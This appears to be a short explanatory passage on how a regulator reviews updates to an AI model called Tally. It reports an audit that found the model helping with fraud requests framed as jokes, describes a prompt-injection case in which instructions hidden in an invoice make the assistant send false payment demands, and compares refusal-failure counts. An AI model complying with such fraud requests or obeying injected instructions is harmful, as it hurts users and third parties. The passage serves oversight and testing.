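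The auditor found update 6 while reading every prompt edit from that quarter. The engineer had classified it as a style change. The auditor asked for a test with fraud requests written as jokes between friends, and the model complied with many of them. The edit had been live for three weeks, so the developer had to search its records for users who had received help with fraud and report the screening error to the regulator.

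Update 7 changes what Tally can do to people who never agreed to use it. A criminal could hide instructions in an invoice and have the assistant send false payment demands to a user's customers, a harm not analysed in the baseline. In its application, the developer proposes that the user confirm every message and that Tally send no more than 20 a day. The regulator could consent on those terms, and raising the daily limit would then be another change.

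For update 8, the new grading software counts 90 failed refusals for the current model and 190 for the smaller one, more than double. Comparing the smaller model's 190 with the 118 that the old software counted for the current model would have understated the rise at 61 per cent. The developer may still have a good case for the smaller model if it can add a protection that makes up for the weaker refusals, but it would have to make that case to the regulator before the switch.
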